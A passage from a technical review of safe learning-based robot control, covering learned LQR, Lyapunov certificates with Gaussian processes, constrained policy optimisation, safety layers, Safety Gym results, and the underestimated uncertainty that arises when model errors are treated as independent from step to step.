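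More data can therefore remove the bias, but only if the experimenter also moves the experiments closer to the equilibrium. This is not possible on some robots. If the experiments have to centre on a point at distance d from the equilibrium, the second term becomes C₂κ(q + d)²/q, which never falls below 4C₂κd. Restarting after every step keeps noise from carrying the state into regions where the remainder is larger, but resetting a physical robot to an exact state is hard. Xin and colleagues checked the effect of small errors in the starting state only in numerical experiments.

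### How much model error a learned regulator tolerates

The standard way to turn A and B into a controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It finds the gain K in u = Kx that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) studies LQR with matrices learned from data. The simplest approach, nominal design, treats the estimates Â and B̂ as exact. In the paper's simulated example, this often produced an unstable loop, even with abundant data.

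A short calculation shows when the loop is safe. The designer computes the closed loop M = Â + B̂K, while the true one is M + Δ, with Δ = (A − Â) + (B − B̂)K. If the estimation errors have norms of at most ε_A and ε_B, and M is stable, the true loop is stable whenever

(ε_A + ε_B‖K‖) · G < 1, where G is the maximum of ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖ over |z| = 1

G measures how strongly the designed loop can amplify a persistent oscillating disturbance. For a single state, it is 1/(1 − |M|). With Â = 1.2, B̂ = 1 and K = −0.7, M is 0.5 and G is 2, so the condition becomes ε_A + 0.7ε_B < 0.5. An LQR design that penalises effort very heavily moves M towards 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and K towards −0.37. G then approaches 6, and the condition tightens to ε_A + 0.37ε_B < 0.17. If B̂ is exact, this low-effort controller tolerates about a third as much error in Â as the first controller.

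Coarse-ID control, the method of Dean and colleagues, fits a model, bounds its error, and then optimises the controller for the worst case within that bound. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes it from nominal control by this explicit treatment of uncertainty. With enough runs, the resulting loop is stable with probability at least 1 − δ, and its extra cost compared with the ideal controller shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. However, the proven bounds can require a great many runs. For three states and one command, with test signals as strong as the noise and 95 per cent confidence, the formula for ε_B gives 0.1 only after about 840,000 runs. The designer can instead estimate the errors with a bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model and refits it many times, but this estimate is itself approximate.

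The theorem also assumes that the true dynamics are linear. For the system with the fitted slope of 0.95, an error bound of this kind would tighten around 0.95 as more data came in and eventually exclude the true slope of 1.2. The robust controller would then no longer be guaranteed to stabilise the system.

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, account for nonlinearity in their safety guarantee. They model the robot, under a fixed controller, as an uncertain linear part plus a nonlinear term with bounded growth, and compute starting states from which every system that fits this model stays within its limits. Their method finds the exact set of these states for one step and a subset of the safe states for an unlimited number of steps. They prove that this subset is more than a negligible part of the state space if the nonlinear term grows slowly enough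 relative to the uncertainty in the linear part.

### Certifying a region for a learned model

Another option is to check a Lyapunov function directly against a learned nonlinear model. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) did this for a fixed controller, using a Gaussian process model. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to a controller that improves as the robot collects data.

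Their certificate has to show that a Lyapunov function v falls at every state in a set v ≤ c. Since no computer can test infinitely many states, the method tests a grid. In outline, every grid point x in the set must satisfy

v(μ(x)) + L_v βσ(x) < v(x) − L_Δ τ

where μ and σ are the GP's mean and uncertainty for the next state, and L_v is a Lipschitz constant of v. The term L_v βσ covers the model error. On the right, τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_Δ bounds how fast the one-step change in v can vary between states. If all the grid points pass, v falls everywhere in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

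Because of the margin L_Δ τ, a coarse grid can reject states from which the loop is stable. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) with v = |x|, the method's general formula gives L_Δ = 1.5. Every grid point with |x| ≤ 3τ then fails the test, although the loop is stable everywhere. Some failures near the equilibrium are unavoidable, because v cannot fall by a fixed amount where it is already close to zero. The theory therefore starts from a small region in which the designer already has a stabilising controller.

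Fine grids are feasible only for small systems. The method measures distance as the sum of the differences in each coordinate. If the region is two units wide in every coordinate and τ is 0.01, a regular grid needs 40,000 points for two state variables and about 26 billion for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adapting the grid spacing.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The GP started from a linearised model with too little mass and no friction, and the controller was a small neural network.

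| Step | In the theory | In the pendulum experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier β | A formula that makes the GP's bounds hold at all states together | Fixed at 2, which gives high probability only for each state separately |
| Lipschitz constants | One constant of v for the whole state space | Local constants of v, which keep the guarantee and speed up exploration |
| Grid | Spacing τ, with the margin L_Δ τ at each point | The same test, but the main text gives no value for τ |
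| Controller update | Exact solution of an intractable optimisation problem | Gradient descent, followed by a new check of the region |
| Exploration | Eventually certifies all that an idealised learner could | No guarantee |

The approximate controller update does not make the robot less safe, because the check comes after the update and the robot can always return to the previous controller. The fixed β, however, weakens the theorem's joint guarantee. The main text also does not give τ, so its readers cannot tell how much of the certified decrease the grid margin used up.

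After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one but still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell. This shows that the simplified method can work on a system with two state variables.

### Better-shaped certificates

A valid Lyapunov function can still certify too small a region if its level sets have the wrong shape. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) therefore train the function itself. They define it as v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network whose layers map zero, and no other input, to zero. This makes v positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, whatever the weights. During training, they simulate the system from states just outside the certified set and reshape v to include the starting states whose trajectories end up inside it. After each update, they repeat the grid check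 with the margin L_Δ τ.

The proof covers the shape of v and the validity of any set that passes the check. It does not show that the set will grow to fill the true region, or even that it will grow at every update. Violations tended to occur near the equilibrium, where v flattens out, so Richards and colleagues gave states there extra weight in training.

Their experiment simulated a pendulum with a torque limit, controlled by an LQR gain computed from linearised dynamics that left out the limit. They compared the neural network with the quadratic function from LQR and with a sixth-order polynomial. The network's certified set grew to cover most of the true region, which they estimated by simulating a grid of starting states. The other two functions certified smaller sets. The polynomial came from a model that included the curvature of gravity but not the torque limit, and its certified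 set was small.

Richards and colleagues checked all three certificates against the full simulated dynamics, including the torque limit, so the linear design reduced coverage without making the certificates invalid. If they had checked the quadratic function against the linear model with no torque limit, it would have passed at every angle, including those from which the pendulum falls. However, they knew the dynamics. With a learned model, the check is only as reliable as the model's error bounds.

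### Linear models in lifted coordinates

Koopman methods are meant to extend linear tools beyond the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. They replace the state x with a longer list of functions of x, chosen so that the list evolves linearly. Sometimes this works exactly. For example, if x₁ halves at each step and x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k) + x₁(k)², the list (x₁, x₂, x₁²) evolves linearly, because x₁² falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

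For most systems no finite list is exact. In the example dx/dt = −x + x³, the powers of x obey

d(xᵐ)/dt = −m xᵐ + m xᵐ⁺²

so each power requires a higher one. If a designer cuts the list off at some power M, the resulting linear system has eigenvalues −1, −3, −5 and so on down to −M. It converges from every start, however long the list, while the true system still diverges beyond |x| = 1. A model fitted to data would have other coefficients, but it would still have to make up for the missing powers.

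A stability proof for a lifted model therefore needs a bound on the lifting error. If the error is at most ε times the size of the lifted state, the designer can use ε in the same kind of condition as for learned LQR. If the bound is a constant, the designer can prove only convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In both cases, the proof must also show that the robot stays where the bound holds. Xin and colleagues remark in passing, in a paper about a different method, that the analysis of Koopman approaches focuses on noiseless data and that the methods may need carefully selected functions. This remark does not rule out results for noisy data.

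### Predicting directly from recorded data

Data-driven predictive control works directly from recorded data, without fitting a model. It relies on Willems' fundamental lemma, a theorem that every trajectory a controllable linear system can follow is a weighted sum of segments from one sufficiently varied recording. The controller searches for the best such sum that matches the robot's recent measurements and respects its constraints.

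On a nonlinear robot, a sum of trajectories is generally not a trajectory. Doubling a recording of a pendulum at 20 degrees gives a gravity torque of 0.68 mgl at 40 degrees, but the true value is 0.64 mgl. Schoellig and colleagues list prediction error bounds for these methods that depend on the size of the noise. These bounds do not cover the error from nonlinearity, which grows with distance from the recorded motion. Schoellig and colleagues call extending the methods to nonlinear systems a major challenge. Existing approaches work only for special classes of systems, require a known set of suitable nonlinear functions, or keep replacing old data with new so that the prediction works as a local linear approximation.

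Schoellig and colleagues test the controller on a simulated car that must drive to a target position. On flat ground the car is linear, and the theorem requires at least 51 data points. With far fewer, the controller found no solution, but once it had enough, it matched predictive control with an exact model. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data to stabilise the car, and some error remained. The bumps were only a centimetre high, but steep enough for gravity to pull on the car with up to about a fifth of its maximum drive. With careful tuning, the controller approached the performance of predictive control with a model that ignored the bumps. The bumps and noise were introduced together, so the results do not show how much of the remaining error came from nonlinearity.

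## Do linearised constraints keep reinforcement learning safe?

A robot that learns by trial and error often has no model of its motion to linearise. Some reinforcement learning methods linearise the safety constraint instead. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) treats the constraint as a linear function of the policy's parameters, while a safety layer treats it as a linear function of the next command.

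### How CPO updates a policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The robot pays a cost, typically 1, for each step it spends in an unsafe state, and the constraint limits the expected total:

J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, usually a neural network with parameters θ, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight.

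Before changing the policy to π′, the algorithm needs to know what π′ will cost. Running π′ to find out could be dangerous, so CPO estimates the cost from runs of the current policy:

J(π′) ≈ J(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra cost of choosing command a in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. The expectation uses states that the old policy visits and commands that the new policy would choose there. The formula would be exact if the states also came from the new policy. Because they come from the old one, it is a surrogate that agrees with the true cost to first order, so it is accurate for small changes to the policy.

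Each update then works as follows.

1. The robot runs the current policy, and the algorithm estimates the cost and the gradients of reward and cost.
2. It linearises the surrogate. If Δ is the change in θ and b is the cost gradient, the constraint becomes J(π) + bᵀΔ ≤ d.
3. It limits how much the behaviour may change, using ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ. The left side is a second-order approximation of the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's choices differ from the old policy's. The changes that satisfy this limit form the trust region.
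4. It finds the Δ that raises the linearised reward most within both limits.
5. It shortens the step until the surrogate constraint and the KL limit hold on the collected samples. This is the line search.

For a policy that draws one command from a Gaussian with a fixed spread, δ = 0.01 lets the mean command move by about 0.14 standard deviations in a typical state.

Approximation errors can still produce a policy that costs too much. If no Δ in the trust region would bring the linearised cost back under the limit, CPO takes a recovery step:

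Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

This step goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that cuts the linearised cost fastest, whatever happens to the reward.

### What the proof covers

Achiam and colleagues start from an update with a full guarantee. It adds a penalty to the surrogate cost that covers the worst effect of visiting different states, so every new policy satisfies the constraint if the initial one does. However, the penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which makes the steps very small. CPO drops the penalty and relies on the trust region, which leaves a weaker guarantee:

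J(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If the constraint cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With a limit of 10, an ε of 0.065 raises the bound above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the term to about 5,600ε.

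The bound also assumes that the update satisfies the surrogate constraint exactly, with true expectations rather than estimates. The linearised update may violate this constraint, so safety also depends on the line search, which rejects any step whose estimated surrogate cost is above the limit. If the estimates are accurate, this check catches violations caused by linearisation error. It cannot catch errors in the estimates, which the proof does not account for.

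The remainder can be large even for a policy with a single parameter θ. Suppose the true cost is θ² and the limit is 1. At θ = 0.5 the cost is 0.25 and the slope is 1, so the linearised constraint allows θ to rise to 1.25, where the true cost is 1.56. A trust region that limits each change to 0.1 stops the update at θ = 0.6, where the cost is 0.36. A line search with exact costs would also prevent the violation. If it multiplied the step by 0.8 after each failed check, it would accept θ = 0.98.

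From θ = 0.9, the linearised constraint allows θ = 1.006 and a true cost of 1.011, an overshoot of about 1 per cent, although the trust region happens to stop this update at exactly θ = 1. In this example the remainder equals the square of the step, so with steps of at most 0.1, a policy that starts within the limit cannot exceed it by more than 0.01. The overshoot is largest when the update starts from about θ = 0.905, and the next update would then bring the cost almost exactly back to 1.

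Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. CPO brought the average cost close to the limit and held it there, while a method that gradually adjusted a penalty sometimes overshot. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. They report that this margin almost fully offset the approximation errors, and that CPO nearly satisfied the constraints even without it.

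One of their problems came from estimation rather than linearisation. On the more complex robots, one setting of the advantage estimator made the estimated cost gradient much too large. The algorithm then took unsafe steps, and preventing them required a different setting.

### A linear model of the next command

CPO limits the cost only on average. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) argue that this does not suit physical systems that must be safe in every state they visit. They propose a safety layer, a simple safety filter that predicts a safety signal c, such as the robot's position along a corridor, one step ahead:

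c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s)ᵀa

A small neural network, trained on 1,000 episodes of random commands, computes the sensitivity g from the state s. The prediction can therefore depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is always linear in the command a. If it exceeds the limit C, the layer replaces a with

a* = a − λg, where λ = (c + gᵀa − C) / (gᵀg)

This is the smallest change that satisfies the linear constraint. Suppose a robot is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.90, and a command of 1 moves it by 0.1. The policy outputs 1, which would take the robot to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 5 and a corrected command of 0.5, so the robot stops exactly at the limit.

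The model has no term for motion that continues without a command, so with a = 0 it predicts that the signal will not change. This is right if the command sets the robot's velocity, but wrong if it sets a force. A spaceship at 0.85 with a speed of 1 reaches 0.95 after a tenth of a second with its engines off, while the model predicts 0.85. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects of some commands could make it intractable to ensure safety in every state. For systems with inertia, they place the limit some distance before the real boundary.

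That slack has to cover the stopping distance. In the spaceship tasks it was 0.05 units, in a corridor one unit wide. If the engines can slow a spaceship by 2 units per second every second, it can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 0.45 units per second. The formula also doesn't limit the size of the corrected command. At that engine power, full thrust moves the spaceship by only 0.01 units in a tenth of a second, so a correction of 0.05 units in that time would need five times the maximum thrust. A predictive safety filter avoids both problems by planning several steps ahead within the limits of the motors.

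The closed-form solution also assumes that at most one constraint is active. In a corner, a robot at (0.85, 0.85) with a limit of 0.90 in both directions might receive the command (1, 1), which would take it to (0.95, 0.95). The layer corrects only for the constraint with the largest λ, so the robot moves to 0.90 in one direction and 0.95 in the other. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tests, where the slack would have absorbed such an error. They suggest learning a joint signal, such as the distance to the nearest wall, when constraints overlap.

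A linear model can mispredict the effect of large commands if that effect is curved. Suppose a command a moves the signal by 0.1a + 0.05a². A linear fit to random commands between −1 and 1 gives a slope of 0.1, because the squared term's effects on the slope cancel between positive and negative commands. From 0.80, the layer would let a command of 1 pass because it predicts a signal of 0.90, but the signal would reach 0.95.

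Dalal and colleagues prove that the formula solves the linearised problem, but not that the real system stays safe. The evidence for safety comes from four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, each run with 10 random seeds. No evaluation episode ended in a violation with the layer, but a significant share did without it, even when the researchers added penalties for approaching the boundary. The tasks suited the method because the robots moved in simple confined spaces and the limits included slack.

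They also report that a lower prediction error did not always give a safer layer. When they collected data by repeating one random command throughout each episode, the model fitted better but the layer worked worse than when they used a new random command at every step. A designer who judges the linear model only by its validation error could therefore pick the less safe version.

### CPO against adaptive penalties

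*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The paper compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, which subtract a penalty for cost from the reward. These methods raise the penalty while the measured cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. The scores below are averages over 18 environments with three seeds each, scaled so that PPO, a standard RL algorithm without constraints, scores 1.

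| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO builds on TRPO, an unconstrained trust-region method. Ray and colleagues call CPO's poor result surprising. One of them, Achiam, had led the work on CPO.

TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty also takes steps based on first-order estimates, so the comparison does not show that linearisation was the cause. A plausible explanation is that the Lagrangian penalty keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the reason. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so a persistent error in its estimates can keep the cost above the limit.

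Six years later, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong found a different order in *SB-TRPO* (2025), where they trained these methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a maintained extension of Safety Gym, with the cost limit set to zero. CPO had a lower average cost than both Lagrangian methods in all seven tasks, but its reward was negative in five. The results varied widely between the five seeds. Wagner and colleagues point out that, with a limit of zero, a Lagrangian penalty can only rise, which makes the outcome very sensitive to the penalty's initial value.

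They attribute CPO's low rewards to its recovery step. In a task where a car should drive in a circle, most of CPO's updates were perpendicular to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. The resulting policy moved back and forth near the centre of the circle and rarely crossed the boundary. The recovery step changes the policy in whatever way reduces the constraint cost fastest, which often means staying away from a hazardous area rather than learning to move safely within it.

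### Linearisation error and sampling error

Sampling error can easily be larger than linearisation error. In the example with cost θ², the overshoot from linearisation is at most 0.01. If the costs of individual runs have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.22, more than twenty times the maximum overshoot.

Rare violations make the estimates even less reliable. Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per update from 20 parallel copies of the robot. If each copy completes one run and 5 per cent of runs contain a violation, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 runs contains one. The algorithm then has no violation to learn from and treats the policy as safe, even if it does not linearise the cost.

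On the harder tasks, no method came close to perfect safety. CPO completed 82 to 86 per cent of runs without a violation in the two tasks where robots navigate to a goal. Wagner and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining violations come from factors that all the methods share, particularly sparse cost signals and noisy gradients. This argument is indirect, because several of the methods also share a linearised cost.

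A direct test takes one policy update and uses enough runs to make sampling error negligible. The difference between the linear prediction and the surrogate is then the linearisation error. The difference between the surrogate and the new policy's measured cost arises because the new policy visits different states. Repeating the estimates with a normal batch of data shows how much error sampling adds.

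SB-TRPO, the method that Wagner and colleagues propose, changes how much cost reduction each update demands. It linearises the cost as CPO does but has no separate recovery phase. Each update must achieve a fraction β of the largest cost reduction m that the linear model predicts within the trust region, and can use the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Their proof includes the remainder. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the cost gradient, then taking a fraction η of the proposed step Δ changes the true cost by at most

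−ηβm + (L/2)η²‖Δ‖²

The cost is therefore certain to fall if η is below 2βm/(L‖Δ‖²). For a neural network, L is usually unknown, so the practical algorithm uses a line search on sampled estimates. The theorem also assumes exact gradients. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO earned positive rewards in all seven tasks, but in the two goal tasks only about two-thirds of its runs were free of violations, a smaller share than with CPO.

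C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a barrier to the KL divergence so that the trust region contains only safe policies. In the tests by Wagner and colleagues, it was safer than CPO in the two goal tasks, at 88 and 89 per cent, but its rewards there were even lower. It was slightly less safe than CPO in three other tasks.

Other recent variants keep CPO's first-order expansion but change the quantity it constrains. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) deals with cost estimates that are too low. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the average cost with a quantile, which limits how often a run may exceed a given cost. Both still depend on small steps to keep the expansion's remainder small.

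### Average limits that allow crashes

A robot can crash because the algorithm violated its constraint or because the constraint allowed the crash. Better approximations help only in the first case. Brunke and colleagues classify limits on expected total cost under the weakest of their three safety levels.

CPO can satisfy its constraint without preventing every failure, as one of its original experiments shows. A point-mass robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, with a cost of 1 for each bomb it hit and a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per run. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, which meant the robot still hit about one bomb in every ten runs.

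Wagner and colleagues trained CPO with limits of 0 and 15 to measure the limit's effect. The table gives the share of runs without any violation.

| Task | Limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives in a circle | 99% | 54% |
| Point robot pushes a box | 77% | 61% |
| Point robot reaches goals | 86% | 69% |
| Swimmer keeps to a speed limit | 99% | 0.1% |

With the higher limit, almost every run of the swimmer broke the speed limit at some point. CPO may still have enforced the average, since a limit of 15 allows some violations in every run.

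Without discounting, a small positive limit does restrict individual crashes. If each crash adds at least 1 to the total, a limit of 0.01 holds the chance of a crash to at most 1 per cent per run. Discounting removes this protection against late crashes. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.007 to the total, so a robot that crashes then in every run still satisfies the limit of 0.01.

A limit of zero rules out every crash, with or without discounting, because costs cannot be negative. But the algorithm then has to establish from a finite number of runs that violations never happen, and the results with a limit of zero show that current methods are far from achieving this. Lagrangian penalties do not solve the problem either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its constraints while the penalty is still adapting, and that physical systems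 often need separate safeguards during training and use. Wagner and colleagues also recommend combining their method with safeguards once the robot is in use.

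## What if model errors are treated as independent from step to step?

Suppose a drone's learned model underestimates air resistance at 5 metres per second. The model is wrong by about the same amount, in the same direction, every time the drone flies at that speed, so the position error builds up steadily over a planned flight. Many planners instead draw a new model error at every step, as if the drag could be too high at one moment and too low at the next, so the errors largely cancel in the prediction. The predicted tube is then too narrow, even if the GP gives the right uncertainty for each single step and the dynamics are exactly linear.

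Scampicchio and colleagues trace the problem to the way planners build long predictions. The GP predicts one step ahead, and the planner applies it repeatedly, using each output as the next input. This method needs only one model and relatively little data, and it has become the main choice in GP-based predictive control. But the planner does not record the model's error at the previous step. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), on industrial batch processes, still uses this kind of prediction, with a linearised update.

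### Full and block-diagonal covariance

A GP's kernel also gives the covariance between the model errors at two states. With the common squared-exponential kernel and no data yet, the correlation between the errors at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. Errors at states one unit apart have a correlation of 0.995 if ℓ is 10, and practically none if ℓ is 0.1.

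Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, collect these covariances in a matrix K, whose entry K(i, j) links the model errors at steps i and j. If the true error is a constant θ with standard deviation σ, three steps give (with semicolons between rows)

K = σ² · [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

The independence assumption replaces this with

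K = σ² · [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

For a robot with several state variables, each entry is a small block, so the second matrix is block-diagonal. The two matrices have the same diagonal, so a test that checks each prediction step separately gives the same result for both.

They differ once errors accumulate. Take x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ, starting exactly at zero and without other noise. If e₀, e₁ and e₂ are the model errors in the first three steps, then

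x(3) = 0.9025e₀ + 0.95e₁ + e₂

The diagonal of K contributes 2.7σ² to the variance of x(3), and the six off-diagonal entries contribute 5.4σ². Treating the errors as independent leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which reduces the predicted standard deviation from 2.9σ to 1.6σ.

### How far the coverage falls

With a constant error, the contributions of all the steps add up directly, so after n steps the standard deviation is

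σ(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05

With a fresh error at each step, only the variances add up, which gives

σ√((1 − 0.95²ⁿ)/(1 − 0.95²))

A planner that assumes errors are independent from step to step would set its nominal 95 per cent interval at the mean plus or minus twice the smaller standard deviation. The last column shows how often that interval contains the true state.

| Steps ahead | True spread (constant θ) | Predicted spread (fresh θ) | Actual coverage |
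|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ | 1.0σ | 95% |
| 2 | 2.0σ | 1.4σ | 84% |
| 5 | 4.5σ | 2.0σ | 63% |
| 10 | 8.0σ | 2.6σ | 48% |
| 20 | 12.8σ | 3.0σ | 36% |
| Long run | 20σ | 3.2σ | 25% |

Treating an error in the slope as independent from step to step can even hide an instability. Suppose x(k+1) = (0.95 + θ)x(k) plus some noise, where θ is fixed but unknown, with a standard deviation of 0.05. There is a 16 per cent chance that the true slope exceeds 1, in which case the state grows without limit. If the planner redraws θ at every step, low slopes soon offset high ones and the predicted variance stays bounded.

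### Four simulated systems

Hewing and colleagues simulated four systems of this kind, each with one state variable, 20,000 times. They also tested their own prediction method, correlated linearisation, which keeps the whole matrix K.

| Model error | Prediction with independent errors | Correlated linearisation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Far too narrow | Almost perfect |
| Offset redrawn at each step | Matches | Almost perfect |
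| Constant error in the slope | Far too narrow | Significant errors |
| Slope error redrawn at each step | Matches | Significant errors |

A planner that assumes independence makes the same prediction for a constant offset as for one that changes at every step, because the GPs describing the two offsets have the same mean and variance at any single state. The simulations show that this prediction can be wrong, but not how large the error would be on a real robot, because the simulated systems had no controller and the GPs had not learned from any data.

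Correlated linearisation evaluates K along the predicted mean path and computes the variance of the final state as

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ K(i, j)

where cᵢ is the product of the slopes that the error from step i still has to pass through. If the planner drops the terms with i ≠ j, it is back at the usual linearised covariance update. The method fails for slope errors because the model error is then θx, which vanishes at x = 0. The mean path decays towards zero, so the method finds almost no model error there, while individual trajectories are still some way from zero and the error still acts on them.

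### Smaller time steps make it worse

Some learned models predict the rate of change dx/dt instead of the next state, and a numerical solver then moves the prediction forward in small time steps h. Smaller steps normally make the solver more accurate, but *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) shows that they make the predicted variance less accurate when model errors are treated as independent from step to step.

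Their simplest example is dx/dt = −ax + B, where B is an unknown constant with variance β. Every trajectory settles at B/a, so the true long-run variance is β/a². The Euler method, which is the simplest solver, gives

(β/a²) · ah/(2 − ah)

if the planner treats the errors as independent. With a = 1 and h = 0.1, the predicted standard deviation is 23 per cent of the true one. With h = 0.01 it is 7 per cent. Each step adds hB to the state and therefore h²β to the variance, so halving h doubles the number of steps but quarters what each one adds. A more accurate solver does not help, because even the exact solution, restarted at every step, multiplies the true variance by tanh(ah/2), which is almost the same factor for small steps.

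Treating model errors as independent from step to step leaves out the covariance between the current state and the model error, although the state depends on that error after the first step. Ridderbusch and colleagues conclude that earlier multi-step predictions have probably underestimated their uncertainty. They add that a shorter time step often comes with more frequent measurements, and the extra data reduce the model's uncertainty, which may partly mask the underestimate.

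One way to avoid treating errors as independent is to replace the Gaussian process (GP) at each solver step with a linear model that has a fixed slope and an uncertain offset, and to track the correlations between offsets at different steps. In a test on dx/dt = x cos x, learned from nine data points, the predicted spread was close to that of 5,000 functions sampled from the GP, though slightly too small. When trajectories started near the unstable equilibrium at zero, the sampled trajectories split into two groups that moved to opposite sides, and the method followed only one group. So far, the method also covers only systems with a single state variable.

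### Repairs and their costs

Trajectory sampling avoids the assumption without approximating the distribution. It works as follows.

1. Draw the next state x(1) from the GP's prediction at x(0).
2. Add this transition to the data, as if the robot had measured it.
3. Recondition the GP and draw x(2).
4. Continue to the end of the horizon, then discard the invented data and start the next trajectory.

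If the first draw implies low drag, later draws at similar speeds will too. The computation for each trajectory grows with the cube of the horizon.

Function sampling draws a whole function at the start and uses it for every step. It draws the function by approximating the GP as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions and sampling the weights at random. The computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. Ten basis functions were enough for the four systems above, but Hewing and colleagues expect complex applications to need hundreds or a few thousand.

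| Repair | How the cost grows with the horizon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory sampling | Cubically, for each trajectory | Needs many trajectories |
| Function sampling | Linearly, for each function | Depends on suitable basis functions |
| Correlated linearisation | Quadratically | Ignores how the model error differs away from the mean path |
| A separate GP for each step | One more model per step, with a longer input | Needs data on whole command sequences |

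Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control*, plan lane changes using a separate GP for each prediction step. They apply the same steering sequence to an accurate model of the car and to the simple model that the planner uses, then record the gap between the two after each step. The GP for step ten learns the ten-step error directly, so the planner doesn't have to propagate errors from one step to the next. To keep the amount of data manageable, they generate only smooth, realistic lane changes. If the planner later chooses an erratic steering sequence, the GPs have to extrapolate.

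Planners that rely on samples also need to know how many are enough. Scampicchio and colleagues describe sampling methods that provably satisfy the constraints over a whole run, but only if the robot's true dynamics are themselves a random draw from the learned GP. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, drop this condition. They rely instead on bounded disturbances and on the same smoothness assumption as Koller and colleagues. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of N sampled functions lies within ε of the true one everywhere, provided that

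N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^(−(C + φ)))

Here C bounds how far the true function may lie from the GP's mean, and φ grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. For δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 550 functions if C + φ is 5, about 81,000 if it is 10, and 1.8 billion if it is 20. The planner builds a small tube around each sampled trajectory to cover ε and the disturbances, and looks for commands that keep all the tubes within the constraints. As the robot moves, the planner discards functions that are inconsistent with new measurements. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is safe and stable with high probability, and report safe operation on a simulated pendulum.

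They also point out a drawback of the worst-case tubes that Koller and colleagues use. These tubes also let the model error change at every step, but always to the most harmful value. This is safe but can be very conservative. In the system x(k+1) = −0.95x(k) + θ, where |θ| ≤ b, a constant error shifts the state by at most 0.51b in the long run, while an error that may switch sign at every step can push it almost 20b away.

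### Independent errors in a 2026 safety shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) also treats model errors as independent from step to step. It combines a learned policy with a linear backup controller. Its shield works like a predictive safety filter, except that the backup trajectory always follows this fixed controller, for 20 steps by default.

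For these predictions the shield uses moment matching, a technique from an earlier method called PILCO. It computes the exact mean and covariance of the GP's output for a Gaussian input, replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and continues from there. The covariance update is

Σ(t) = Σ(t−1) + S + C + Cᵀ

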